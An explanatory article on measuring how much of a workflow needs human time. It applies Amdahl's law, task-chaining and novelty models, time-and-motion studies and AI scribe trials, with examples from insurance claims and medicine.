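# How much of a workflow needs human judgment: measuring it before automating

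## What the human-required share is and how it limits speedup

A workflow is the series of steps that turns a request into a finished result, such as an insurance claim into a payment or a bug report into a repaired program. When an organisation automates a workflow, software takes over some steps and people keep the rest. The human-required share, h, is the least human time the workflow needs to meet a stated standard with a stated technology, divided by the human time it took before automation. If a job once took a person ten hours, and the best available system still needs two hours of a person's attention to do it equally well, h is 0.2.

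h matters because it limits the speedup. However fast the software becomes, that job still takes two hours of somebody's time, so the same staff can never get through such jobs more than five times as fast. This limit is useful to a company deciding whether to buy the system and to anyone forecasting how far AI could speed up an industry or a field of research. But h is much easier to define than to estimate. It is easy to record the hours people work but hard to find out which of those hours required a person, and several figures that look like h measure something else.

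### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic comes from computer design. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the idea that engineers would get very fast machines by wiring many processors together. About 40% of the instructions in production runs went on what Amdahl called data management housekeeping, and this work seemed to be sequential, so that extra processors could not share it out. A machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the housekeeping, but would hardly cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore hold throughput to between five and seven times the sequential rate, whatever happened to the rest of the program. (Half of 40% is 20%, and one divided by 0.2 is five.)

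If Amdahl had used the 40% unchanged, the speedup limit would have been 2.5. He got a higher figure by estimating how small the housekeeping share could get. Similarly, h measures how small the human share of a workflow could get, rather than how people currently spend their day.

Amdahl's paper has no equations. The formula that now carries Amdahl's name appears in later work, including Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, and with h in place of the serial part of a program it runs:

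S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

S is the overall speedup, and k is the factor by which automation speeds up everything outside the human-required share, h. If the original workflow takes 1 unit of time, the human part still takes h after automation, while the rest drops from 1 − h to (1 − h)/k. The new total is h + (1 − h)/k, so dividing the old time by the new gives S = 1/(h + (1 − h)/k).

If 20% of the original time requires a human (h = 0.2) and software makes the rest 10 times faster (k = 10), the new time is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original, a speedup of 3.6. Raising k to 100 increases the speedup to 4.8. As k grows without limit, the speedup S approaches 1/h, the speedup ceiling, which is 5 in this case. Halving h to 0.1 while keeping k at 10 gives a speedup of 5.3, more than even infinitely fast software could deliver at h = 0.2.

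The same formula shows that a fast tool speeds up a job only slightly if it touches a small part of it. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, takes a process in which people spend 20% of the time producing a candidate design. A tool that does this 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235, and an infinitely fast one by 1.25. In *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, Mathews (2026) applied the limit to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps largely on their own. Mathews counts as human all the time the system has to wait for a person to clarify a request, make a judgment call, review a result or approve it. The maximum speedup is 2 if this waiting fills half the workflow and 20 if it fills a twentieth. The maximum rises steeply as h nears zero, so small errors in estimating h change it most there.

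Gustafson quoted Amdahl's formula to attack how people used it. The formula assumes a fixed amount of work, but people who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem. At Sandia National Laboratories, Gustafson's group ran three programs with serial parts of 0.4 to 0.8% on a machine with 1,024 processors. The formula would allow speedups of roughly 110 to 200 on a problem of fixed size. The group reached speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 by letting the problem grow with the machine.

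To apply Gustafson's argument to office work, suppose that after automation people account for 20% of the time and software for 80%, with the software working at ten times human speed. Doing that enlarged job by hand would take 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 times as long. This is a fair measure of how much more the office now does, but not of how much sooner it would finish the old job, and an insurer can't process more claims than its customers file. The figure also depends on the human part staying the same size while the job grows, which was roughly true of Gustafson's programs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) assumes instead that when people direct AI, the effort of specifying a task, breaking it up, checking the output and correcting it grows in proportion to the task. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is built into the model. Which assumption fits depends on the work. Making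 one decision per claim takes about the same time whether the file runs to ten pages or a thousand, but checking every page takes longer as the file grows.

### A worked example: the insurance claim

In a hypothetical example, an insurance claim takes a person 100 minutes to process. The table lists the steps and two ways of counting the work that must stay human.

| Step | Human minutes before automation | Counting the decision only | Counting decision, sign-off and checking |
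|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering files | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Drafting | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Deciding | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Signing off | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Checking the software's work | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Total** | **100** | **10** | **28** |
| h | | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Speedup ceiling | | 10 | 3.6 |

The ten minutes of deciding are arbitration, in which a person chooses between options, settles an ambiguity or accepts a result that the system cannot settle by itself. A person also still signs off the claim, and spends eight new minutes comparing the software's summary and draft with the file. Those eight minutes are supervision time, the human time that automation adds through specifying the task, checking output and correcting errors. Counting sign-off and supervision as well as arbitration lowers the ceiling on speedup from 10 to 3.6.

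Supervision time makes the formula slightly wrong, because the formula assumes that the human and automated parts add up to the original 100 minutes. In this example, the software takes over 80 minutes of work and people still spend 28, for a total of 108. At k = 10, the claim takes 28 + 80/10 = 36 minutes, while the formula gives 35.2. The gap is trivial here and disappears at the ceiling, but it widens as supervision grows.

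Mistakes that the checker misses take up more human time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models workflows in which AI supplies a quick first draft and some of its errors come back later as rework. One of its conditions for AI to rescue an overloaded workflow is that review plus expected rework must take less human attention than doing the task by hand, which is much harder to achieve than producing drafts faster. If one claim in ten came back and took an hour to correct, the average claim would need six more minutes, raising h to 0.34 and lowering the ceiling to 2.9. If checking and repair used up all the time saved, the least-time method would be the old one, and h would be 1.

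### Four shares that are not h

The most common substitute for h is the observed human share, the fraction of working time people are seen to spend on an activity, whether or not the work needs it. The management consultant Michael Hammer (1990) gave an example in *Reengineering Work*. Ford employed more than 500 people in accounts payable in North America, and they spent most of their time on mismatches between the purchase order, the receiving document and the supplier's invoice. Anybody timing the department would have concluded that investigating mismatches was the main work that needed people. Ford's managers at first hoped that better computer systems would cut staff by 20%. Then Ford stopped using invoices. The receiving clerk checked each delivery against a database, and the computer matched three items where people had matched fourteen. Headcount fell by 75% where the new process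 ran, so most of the observed work had been a product of the old procedure.

Hammer also described regional insurance offices that regularly sent reports to a head office, where staff filed them and never used them. Timing the work would have included those tasks too. The ten minutes of sign-off in the claim above may be just as unnecessary. If the signature protects nobody, h would fall from 0.28 to 0.18 and the speedup ceiling would rise to 5.6.

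Observation can also underestimate the human time required, because people sometimes do less than the standard demands. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers facing a long queue rationally check fewer of the AI's outputs, just when checking matters most. The hours they record in a busy month will therefore be lower than the work requires.

Counting tasks or cases instead of minutes can also give the wrong h. Deciding is one of the claim's five original steps but takes a tenth of its time, while reading, also one step, takes 40 minutes. The insurer Lemonade reported case counts in its annual report for 2025. At the end of that year, its software took the first notice of a claim without human intervention 96% of the time and handled roughly 55% of claims automatically from start to finish. If the other 45% took as long by hand as the automated claims would have, and people still did all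 the work on them, h would be 45% and the ceiling would be 2.2. But the claims that go to people may well be the hard ones. If they took 100 minutes each by hand and the automated claims would have taken 20, people would keep 80% of the original work and the ceiling would be about 1.2. Lemonade also says its software does much of the preparation on the claims it passes to people, which would lower h. Calculating h would require the minutes per claim before and after automation.

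The human-required share of cost differs from the share of time whenever wages differ. If a senior examiner decides and signs, and earns three times as much per hour as the clerk who does everything else, those 20 minutes are a fifth of the time but 43% of the wage bill. An accountant measuring cost and a scheduler measuring time could therefore give quite different numbers for the human part of the same claim, and both be right.

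Elapsed time is even further from working time. Hammer mentions an insurer that estimated it took 22 days to process an application but that people worked on it for only 17 minutes. Even counting only eight hours a day, the work took less than 0.2% of the total time, and software that did all of it instantly would deliver the answer only 17 minutes sooner. Another insurer, Mutual Benefit Life, focused on reducing the waiting. Its applications had passed through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people, and usually took 5 to 25 days. The company gave each application to a single case manager supported by an expert system (software that applies specialists' rules), and the average fell to between two and five days.

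So h directly limits how much human time a job takes, but only indirectly affects when the job is finished. *Between Spark and Silicon* makes this point about chip design, where elapsed time depends on the critical path (the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another) and on when people and tools are available. A faster generator may not shorten the job if its output was already waiting for a compulsory review, and the queue for review can also grow. Mathews, drawing on Donald Reinertsen's work on product development, treats the person who reviews agents' output as a single server. Compared with the queue for a reviewer who is busy half the time, the queue is 4 times as long when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 9 times at 90% and 19 times at 95%. An office could therefore cut the human minutes per claim and still make customers wait longer, if the rate at which claims reached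 the reviewer rose by more than the minutes per claim fell.

### Why every estimate carries a date

The definition of h names a standard and a technology, and both of them move.

A change in the law can raise the human-required share, h, even if the software stays the same. The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), a bill on the use of AI in insurance claims, provides that a qualified human professional must decide any denial or reduction of a claim. If AI helped process the claim, this person must also analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI and review the accuracy of its output. In the worked example, a person would again have to do the 40 minutes of reading for each claim the insurer denies or reduces. For those claims, h rises from 0.28 to 0.68 and the ceiling on speedup falls from 3.6 to about 1.5. If the insurer denies or reduces one claim in ten, the average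 h across all claims is 0.32.

A rule that a person must make a decision doesn't fix how long the person spends on it. *A new law in this state bans automated insurance claim denials* (Arcand, 2025) describes an Arizona law that requires a licensed physician to review a health claim individually, using independent medical judgment, before an insurer denies it. That review might take a conscientious physician half an hour and a hurried one two minutes, so an estimate of h has to specify what counts as a proper review.

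Technology, by contrast, mostly lowers h. Mathews describes an agent that changed a communications protocol across 67 files, including client libraries in ten programming languages, in 20 to 30 minutes. Nobody read all 67 files. The company had already written a large set of automatic tests that defined correct behaviour, so Mathews spent a few minutes on a review that would have taken hours by hand. This is a company's account of its own success, but the mechanism is plausible: people had put their judgment into the tests once and did not have to exercise it again for every file. However, Mathews does not expect h to fall steadily to zero, since teams that save time this way tend to take on harder projects, which bring new decisions. A harder project is strictly a different workflow with its own h, but a firm that tracks one figure for all its work would see it fall and rise again.

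### What kinds of evidence bear on h

Theoretical models can explain why some work stays with people and whether better systems should be expected to reduce it. Time-and-motion studies, in which observers time people at their jobs, can show where the hours go now. Exposure ratings, which are judgments of whether AI could cut the time a task takes by a set amount without loss of quality, can indicate how much of an occupation AI might affect. Logs from deployed agents can show how often people approve, answer, correct or stop a run. Estimates of time saved, from transcripts, surveys or randomised trials, can quantify how much faster people work with their current tools. Trials that remove human review and then check the results come closest to measuring the human-required share as defined, because they can show whether the work still meets its standard without the person.

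## Models of why some work stays with people

In the insurance claim above, a person decides the claim, checks the software's work and signs off, and each step stays human for a different reason. The person decides because they know what the insurer wants from a settlement, which the software doesn't. They check because no program can reliably tell whether the summary matches the file. They sign because somebody must be accountable for the payment. A claimant whose house has burned down may also want to talk to a person. Keeping these reasons separate is useful because different changes would remove them: better inference of what people want, better automatic tests, a new law, or a change in what claimants prefer.

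### Prediction and judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, formalise the idea that only the person knows what is wanted. They split a decision into prediction, which is estimating what state the world is in, and judgment, which is working out how good or bad each action would be in each state. A decision maker picks an action x to maximise the expected value of a payoff u(x, θ), where θ is the unknown state. Agrawal and colleagues assume that only a person can work out the payoff function u, and that doing so requires time and effort, whereas textbook decision theory takes u as given.

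One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. A program can estimate the chance of fraud, but the bank also has to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and by approving a thief. If the first mistake costs $50 in lost business and the second costs $500, the bank should refuse any payment whose chance of fraud exceeds 50/(50 + 500), or about 9%. If refusing an honest customer also costs $500, the cutoff rises to 50%. A better fraud detector improves the estimate but doesn't determine the cutoff.

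However, a person doesn't have to judge every case separately. Once the bank has settled on the two costs, a program can apply the cutoff to a million payments. Agrawal and colleagues argue that engineers can program a driverless car because someone already knows what it should do in each situation. They speculate that people will mostly handle situations of middling frequency, which a machine can identify but for which nobody has yet worked out a standard answer. When a machine can't identify the situation, the best available choice may be a default action, which a machine can also take. The most complex cases could therefore be easier to automate than moderately complex ones.

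Better prediction can therefore also create human work, by identifying situations where a person's judgment now beats the default. After a firm buys a better predictor, its staff might spend longer on each case. But they would be making better decisions, so h measured against the old standard would not have risen.

The model assumes that only people can judge, an assumption that looks weaker now than in 2019 because language models infer much of what a user wants from the request and its context. The same economists, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, make a more limited claim in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), which treats AI tools as substitutes for skill in carrying out work and allows that a tool may or may not complement judgment.

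### Checking, accountability and preference

Even a system that knows what people want can make mistakes, and somebody or something has to catch them. Wu (2026) argues in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* that the old division between routine and non-routine work matters less than whether the work can be measured. If Wu is right, a complicated program with good tests may need less human time than a simple letter that someone has to read.

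Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, asks what would happen if machine checking also became very cheap. One problem is that automatic checkers can share blind spots. Hill cites a test in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Cheap checking can also create more work for people. Hill imagines a firm that used to check a 10% sample of its transactions and now checks them all. If the checker flags 2% of the transactions it checks and a person must review each flag, the human caseload grows tenfold.

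Hill also separates evaluation, which is checking whether something meets a criterion, from authorisation, which is deciding whether the grounds are good enough for the organisation to commit itself. Even if evaluation becomes cheaper, somebody still has to authorise actions. But a manager can authorise a whole class of actions in advance through a policy, so nobody has to approve each one.

The law sometimes forbids that shortcut. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Software used in these reviews must also rely on the patient's own clinical information, according to the law firm Fenwick's guide, *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review and Management*. Like the Arizona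 law, these provisions stop an insurer from replacing the physician but set no minimum time for the physician's review, so software can still leave the physician very little to do.

Before California passed its law, doctors at the health insurer Cigna were denying some claims with almost no review. Regulators expected them to examine patient records before denying a claim. ProPublica reported that a Cigna program flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments, and that doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing any records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. A later article, republished by the physicians' group PNHP, gave the average as 1.2 seconds a case. Cigna's target for a different kind of decision, approving expensive treatment in advance, was four minutes, or 200 times as long. Cigna said it created the batch system to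 speed up the approval of certain routine claims.

A doctor still signed every denial, but 1.2 seconds is only about long enough to sign, and a proper review would have included reading the records.

Preference is different because the customer may want the time itself. Cutting a half-hour talk with an adviser to one minute would take away most of what the customer came for. But people don't always prefer a person. Hill cites research that found people sometimes avoid machine advice and sometimes value it, so whether preference adds to h depends on who the customers are and what they ask for.

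### The novelty model

Liang's model, from March 2026, leaves law and preference aside and puts the other two reasons into one equation. A task consists of E small decisions. A fraction of them, ν (the Greek letter nu), are novel, meaning that the AI agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. Total human effort is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E

For each novel decision, it takes the person one unit of effort to specify what they want, which gives the ν in the brackets. The other three terms are the average effort per decision spent verifying the output (c_v), correcting errors (c_c) and decomposing the task into pieces the agent can handle (c_d).

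The model rests on five assumptions:

- Decisions are roughly independent, so settling one doesn't settle others.
- Each decision is either novel or routine, and a constant fraction are novel.
- Verifying the output requires a person to inspect it.
- The person knows from the start what they want.
- The agent doesn't learn during the task.

Liang gives ν the role that the serial part of a program plays in Amdahl's law, but using ν as the human-required share can be misleading, as Liang's own simulations show. In the low-novelty setting, 10% of decisions are novel, so specification takes 0.10 units per decision on average. Checking adds another 0.05. The agent gets 70% of novel decisions wrong even after the person has specified them, along with 5% of routine ones, so it makes an error on 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.115 of all decisions. Each error takes 2 units to correct, which adds 0.23.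 The total is 0.38, nearly four times the novel fraction.

The same calculation reproduces the results of all four of Liang's settings. None of them includes any effort for decomposition.

| Setting | Specifying (ν) | Checking | Correcting | Total effort per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low novelty | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Medium novelty | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| High novelty | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 |
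| Medium novelty, better agent | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The better agent in the last row gets 70% of novel decisions and 99% of routine ones right, and catches 80% of its own errors. The person then has almost nothing to correct, and ν is close to the total. How much ν understates human effort therefore depends mostly on how many errors reach the person. Liang chose these error rates rather than measuring them, and the assumption that an agent fails 70% of the time after being told what to do is harsh. If the agent in the low-novelty setting handled novel decisions as well as routine ones once it had its instructions, the total would be 0.25, still two and a half times ν.

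These totals have to be converted to get h, because they measure effort in specifications and h is the ratio of human time to the time the work took by hand. If specifying a decision takes half as long as doing that part of the work by hand, the low-novelty total gives an h of 0.19 and a speedup ceiling of about 5. Counting only the novel decisions would give an h of 0.05 and a ceiling of 20.

Liang assumes that human effort grows in proportion to the task, but derives that the only alternative is no growth at all, which requires all four terms in the brackets to be zero. Improving one term only lowers the effort per decision. This result also follows almost directly from the assumptions, since four constants that can't be negative add up to zero only when each is zero. Liang describes it as the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

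For estimating h, though, the effort per decision matters more than whether growth is proportional, and that effort can become very small. Suppose a person has to check an agent's work often enough that each stretch between checks has more than an 80% chance of being error-free. By Liang's formula, an agent that gets 95% of steps right needs a check every 4 steps. At 99% it needs one every 22 steps, and at 99.9% one every 223. The number of checks still grows in proportion to the length of the task, but the 99.9% agent needs fewer than one-fiftieth as many as the 95% agent.

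If a system learned during the task, the effort spent on specification would no longer grow in proportion to the number of decisions. Suppose the chance that a decision is novel fell as 1/t, where t counts the decisions made so far. A task of 1,000 decisions would then need about 7 specifications instead of 100. The person would still have to check the output and correct routine errors. With Liang's other low-novelty numbers unchanged, total effort would fall from about 380 units to about 170, and most of the remaining effort would still grow with the task. Liang considers learning the most likely way for the framework to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no current system learned in this way.

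Automatic checking affects the other terms. If tests replaced all human inspection and let the agent fix 80% of its own errors, low-novelty effort would drop from 0.38 to about 0.15 per decision, and two-thirds of that would be specification. Liang argues that specification would still be needed even with perfect tests, because knowing that an output is wrong doesn't tell anyone what the right one would be. But Liang's formula for the effect of automatic checking also lets perfect tests remove 80% of the novelty term, which would lower the total to 0.04. The speedup ceiling is almost four times higher at 0.04 than at 0.15. The lower figure makes sense when the tests already contain what the person wants, as in the protocol change Mathews described, while the higher one fits better when the tests can only detect faults.

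Relaxing the other assumptions can decrease or increase human effort. One high-level instruction can settle many later decisions, so people have less to specify. But people often discover what they want only by reacting to a draft, which adds work. Liang gives the example of asking an agent to spend $10,000 building an app that earns $100,000 a year. The goal sounds complete, but it leaves out objections the person discovers only when the agent proposes something legally dubious or something that would collapse after six months.

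### The chaining model

Liang assumes that every decision needs a fixed amount of checking, but people often check one finished product instead. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) built an economic model of this habit in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treating a workflow as an ordered sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and then review the result. AI can also do a "chain" of adjacent steps, passing its output from each to the next, while the person reviews only the final result.

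If a person needs t minutes to prompt the AI and check the final step once, and the AI gets each step i right with probability q_i, the expected human time for a chain of n steps is

t / (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n)

The chain succeeds only if every step does, and the person retries it until it works. Adding a step lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds but doesn't require another check.

Because of this shared check, it can be best to automate a step that a person does better. Suppose an analyst takes 8 minutes to clean some data and 40 minutes to write a report from it. Prompting the AI and checking its work takes 10 minutes for either step, and the AI succeeds 90% of the time on each. Either step then takes an average of 10/0.9 = 11.1 minutes of the analyst's time with AI, which is slower than cleaning by hand but faster than writing the report by hand. Cleaning by hand and using AI for the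 report takes 8 + 11.1 = 19.1 minutes. Having the AI do both steps, with one check at the end, takes 10/(0.9 × 0.9) = 12.3 minutes. Automating the cleaning as well therefore saves time, even though the analyst is quicker at it, and lowers h from 0.40 to 0.26.

The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues compare two workflows that contain the same steps in different orders. A job of ten steps, each taking 5 minutes by hand, illustrates the comparison. AI always gets the five easy steps right but gets the five hard ones right only one time in ten, so a person does the hard ones. In the first workflow, easy and hard steps alternate, and each easy step needs its own check. In the second, all the easy steps come first and share one check. The table gives the human time for each workflow, compared with 50 minutes by hand, for the original example's 1-minute check and for a 4-minute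 check.

| Order of steps | Human time with 1-minute checks | h | Human time with 4-minute checks | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard alternate | 30 minutes | 0.60 | 45 minutes | 0.90 |
| Easy steps first | 26 minutes | 0.52 | 29 minutes | 0.58 |

The steps and the technology are the same in both rows, so h depends on how the steps are arranged and can't be found by labelling each step "human" or "AI" and adding up the human ones. With the slower check, an easy step takes 4 minutes of human time when it stands alone and less than 1 minute as part of the run of five. Demirer and colleagues see a similar contrast in teaching. A lecturer does research, makes slides and prepares examples in one block, which AI could do in a single run, while a tutor does the same kinds of work between exchanges with the student.

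Chaining also makes the gains from better AI uneven. In one of the paper's two-step examples, the cost of labour falls from 18 to about 12.5 as a measure of AI quality rises from 0.25 to 0.77. Chaining both steps then becomes worthwhile, and the cost falls to 2 as quality rises to 1. An estimate of h made just below such a threshold would soon be out of date.

The model's weakest assumption is that the final check takes the same effort however long the chain is, and still catches a mistake made anywhere in it. An error in cleaning data may not show in a well-written report. The analyst would then either miss it and produce work that falls short of the standard, or have to check the data separately. With separate checks, using AI for both steps takes 22 minutes, and cleaning the data by hand becomes the better choice again.

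To test the model, Demirer and colleagues used roughly 18,000 tasks from O*NET, a US database of what people do in each occupation, and records showing which of those tasks people brought to the AI model Claude. A task was about 12 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it was too. The difference shrank to 4 or 5 points when they compared similar tasks across occupations. These results modestly support the model. A language model supplied the task order, runs of AI tasks averaged only 1.45 tasks, and the records don't show whether people skipped the checks between tasks, which is where the model's savings come from.

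The model also holds the set of steps fixed, but people often change how they do the remaining work once AI has taken over the rest. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and puts more care into strategy. The lawyer may work as many hours as before and give the client better advice. Anyone timing that lawyer would find that AI had saved no time, even though the lawyer could now match the old service in much less time.

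## Watching people work: time-and-motion studies

In a time-and-motion study, an outside observer times people at work, usually to raise productivity (Kalne and Mehendale, 2022, *The Purpose of Time-Motion Studies (TMSs) in Healthcare*). Frederick Winslow Taylor began timing workers at a Philadelphia steel company in the 1880s, and Frank and Lillian Gilbreth later filmed people to study individual movements.

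The pioneers of time-and-motion studies wanted to know how long a job should take, which is close to what h measures. Taylor wrote in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) that Frank Gilbreth cut the movements needed to lay a brick from 18 to 5, partly by raising the bricks on an adjustable scaffold so that the bricklayer no longer stooped for each one. Most modern studies, many of them in hospitals, record how long work actually takes, so they measure the observed human share.

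### How observers time people

In continuous observation, an observer follows one worker and records when each activity starts and stops. Westbrook, Duffield and colleagues (2011), in *How much time do nurses have for patients?*, did this with 57 nurses on two wards of a Sydney hospital. They drew up ten non-overlapping categories, such as direct care, medication, documentation and walking between tasks. They used staff rosters to work out how many minutes to watch each grade of nurse in each hour of the day. The observers, all experienced nurses or doctors, followed a nurse for about an hour at a time and recorded every task, and who else was involved, on a handheld computer. In 191.3 hours they recorded 13,830 tasks, and the nurses changed task about every 55 seconds.

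Two observers can watch the same nurse and choose different categories, so researchers have pairs of observers record the same session independently. They usually report the result as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the fraction of the time the observers agree and p_e is the fraction expected by chance. If they agree 80% of the time and would agree 45% of the time by chance, κ is 0.35/0.55, or 0.64. Westbrook's observers stayed above 0.89 throughout. *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care* (Sumner, Chew and colleagues, 2026) used ten observers and 27 task codes in Singapore, and reported a κ of 0.62 to 0.69 in training sessions. Its observers disagreed on roughly one 30-second interval in five, so small differences between the study's detailed codes mean little.

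Work sampling is cheaper because one observer can cover a whole ward, looking at each worker at random moments and noting what that person is doing. The statistician L. H. C. Tippett developed it in British cotton mills, where an observer could look at many looms in turn. If a doctor is with a patient in 270 of 1,000 observations, the estimated share of time spent with patients is 27%. Work sampling doesn't show how long each task lasts or the order of the tasks. The order matters for estimating h, because in the chaining model it determines how many checks people have to make. *Assessing Program Efficiency*, a study of a rural mental health service in Australia, describes continuous observation as more reliable than work sampling or asking people to report their own time.

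People may also work differently when someone is watching. Westbrook and colleagues gave nurses no warning of observation periods and ran dummy sessions to get them used to being followed. A study's rules can also change the work. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) timed nine clinicians in Singapore and required them to finish their notes during or straight after each consultation, when some might otherwise have left them for the evening. Computer logs don't need an observer, but they may record how long a note was open rather than how long anyone worked on it. Other options for desk work include screen recordings of programmers and time tracking by AI researchers.

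### Sampling error and repeated observations

If the looks in a work-sampling study are independent, the standard error of an estimated share p from n looks is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.27 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.27 × 0.73/1,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 30%. Halving the error would take 4,000 observations.

Repeated observations of one worker are not independent. A doctor who types slowly will do so all day, so the twentieth observation of that doctor adds less information than the first observation of somebody new. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per worker and ρ is the fraction of the variation that comes from differences between workers. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* puts ρ at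 0.39 for the time emergency physicians spent documenting each case. At that value, 1,000 cases from 50 physicians have a design effect of 8.4 and provide as much information as about 119 independent cases. If the 1,000 cases came from 200 physicians, they would provide as much as about 390.

If ρ were also 0.39 for the work-sampling example, with 20 observations of each of 50 doctors, the standard error would be 4.1 points instead of 1.4. The true correlation is probably lower, since doctors switch activities all day, but researchers often have to guess it. *Assessment of a novel scanner-supported system*, a study of health records in Uganda, assumed a design effect of just 1.25 and raised its planned sample from 120 observations to 150.

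The correlation between observations of the same worker can help when a study watches each worker under two conditions, because the worker's habits affect both measurements. When Tan and colleagues treated all 169 consultations as independent, the fall in documentation time with an AI tool was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). It became significant (P = 0.04) when their model accounted for which clinician held each consultation.

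### How physicians spend the day

The best-known figures for office medicine come from *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky et al., 2016). Observers followed 57 US physicians in family medicine, internal medicine, cardiology and orthopaedics for a total of 430 hours. The physicians spent 27.0% of the office day face to face with patients and 49.2% on electronic records and desk work. Twenty-one of them also kept after-hours diaries and reported another one to two hours of work a night, mostly on records. Adding that time to an observed day of about seven and a half hours would lower the face-to-face share to between 21% and 24%.

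If only the time with patients needs a human, h is 0.27 and the speedup ceiling is 3.7. But one could equally argue that only the records and desk work can be automated, which leaves 50.8% of the day to humans and lowers the ceiling to 2.0. The observations don't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

Neither figure is h, because each activity mixes work that needs a person with work that doesn't. Desk work includes reading a test result and deciding whether to change a dose. A visit includes asking for a list of medicines, which the patient could have entered on a form. Timing an activity doesn't measure how much of it needs a person, so suppose that a third of the desk work does, three quarters of the time with patients does, and none of the remaining 23.8% of the day does. Then h would be 0.16 + 0.20, or about 0.37, and the ceiling would be 2.7.

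The study also followed only physicians, while h includes everyone's time. If a nurse took over the typing, the physicians' desk share would fall, but a person would still be doing the work. The study also dates from 2016, so it doesn't include time spent checking the output of AI tools developed since then.

### Choosing the categories

The choice of categories can matter far more than sampling error. In the first year of Westbrook's study, nurses spent 37.0% of their time with patients but only 20.4% on direct care, based on the same nurses and the same hours. The first figure includes every task done with a patient present, including giving out medicines, while the second includes only tasks in the direct care category, such as bathing, dressing wounds and talking to the patient. The gap between them is 16.6 points, while the 95% confidence interval on each figure extends only about two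 points either way.

The choice of measure also affects the trend. Two years later, the share of time nurses spent with patients was 35.7%, not significantly different from before, while the share spent on direct care had risen to 24.8%. A manager could have concluded that nurses were giving patients more of their time, or that they weren't, depending on which measure they used.

Even the way a study classifies breaks can affect its results. Sumner and colleagues counted breaks as indirect care and reported that enrolled nurses, who do much of the bathing and feeding, spent 46% of their daytime task time on direct care. Excluding breaks raises the figure to 52%, which makes direct care the larger part of the job. Their percentages are also shares of total task time, which counts overlapping tasks separately. Registered nurses logged 834 minutes of tasks in a 690-minute day shift because they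 were often doing two things at once.

Comparisons between hospitals have the same problem. *A Time Study of Physicians’ Work in a German University Eye Hospital* reports that physicians there spent 40% of their time in contact with patients, and cites studies elsewhere with figures from 17% to 34%. Some of that spread reflects different specialties, and several of the other studies covered only junior doctors. Some may also reflect habits in how each hospital organises its work.

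### AI scribes: how much note-writing was necessary

Software can now draft clinical notes, which makes it possible to test whether clinicians need to write them or do so out of habit. An AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and writes a note, which the clinician checks, edits and signs. If the note needed only the clinician's check, documentation time should fall substantially.

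In randomised trials, AI scribes have modestly reduced the time physicians spend on notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual method for two months. Compared with the usual method, time spent in notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and by 1.7% with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, though the DAX Copilot result was not statistically significant. The confidence intervals overlap, so the trial doesn't establish that one product saves more time than the other.

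Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, and the trial averaged over all visits. If Nabla's whole saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which physicians used it, time in notes fell by roughly a third in those visits. This estimate is rough because physicians may have picked the visits that suited the tool.

In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) gave 66 Wisconsin clinicians access to an AI scribe in three waves, in random order. The typical clinician used it for 71% of notes. With the most extreme 0.5% of readings excluded, time in notes fell by 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes, per eight-hour day. Work outside office hours fell by 0.19 hours, but that result was not significant once the researchers removed outliers. The ten clinicians who gave interviews said they rarely worked outside office hours after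 adopting the scribe, which is more favorable than the trial's average result.

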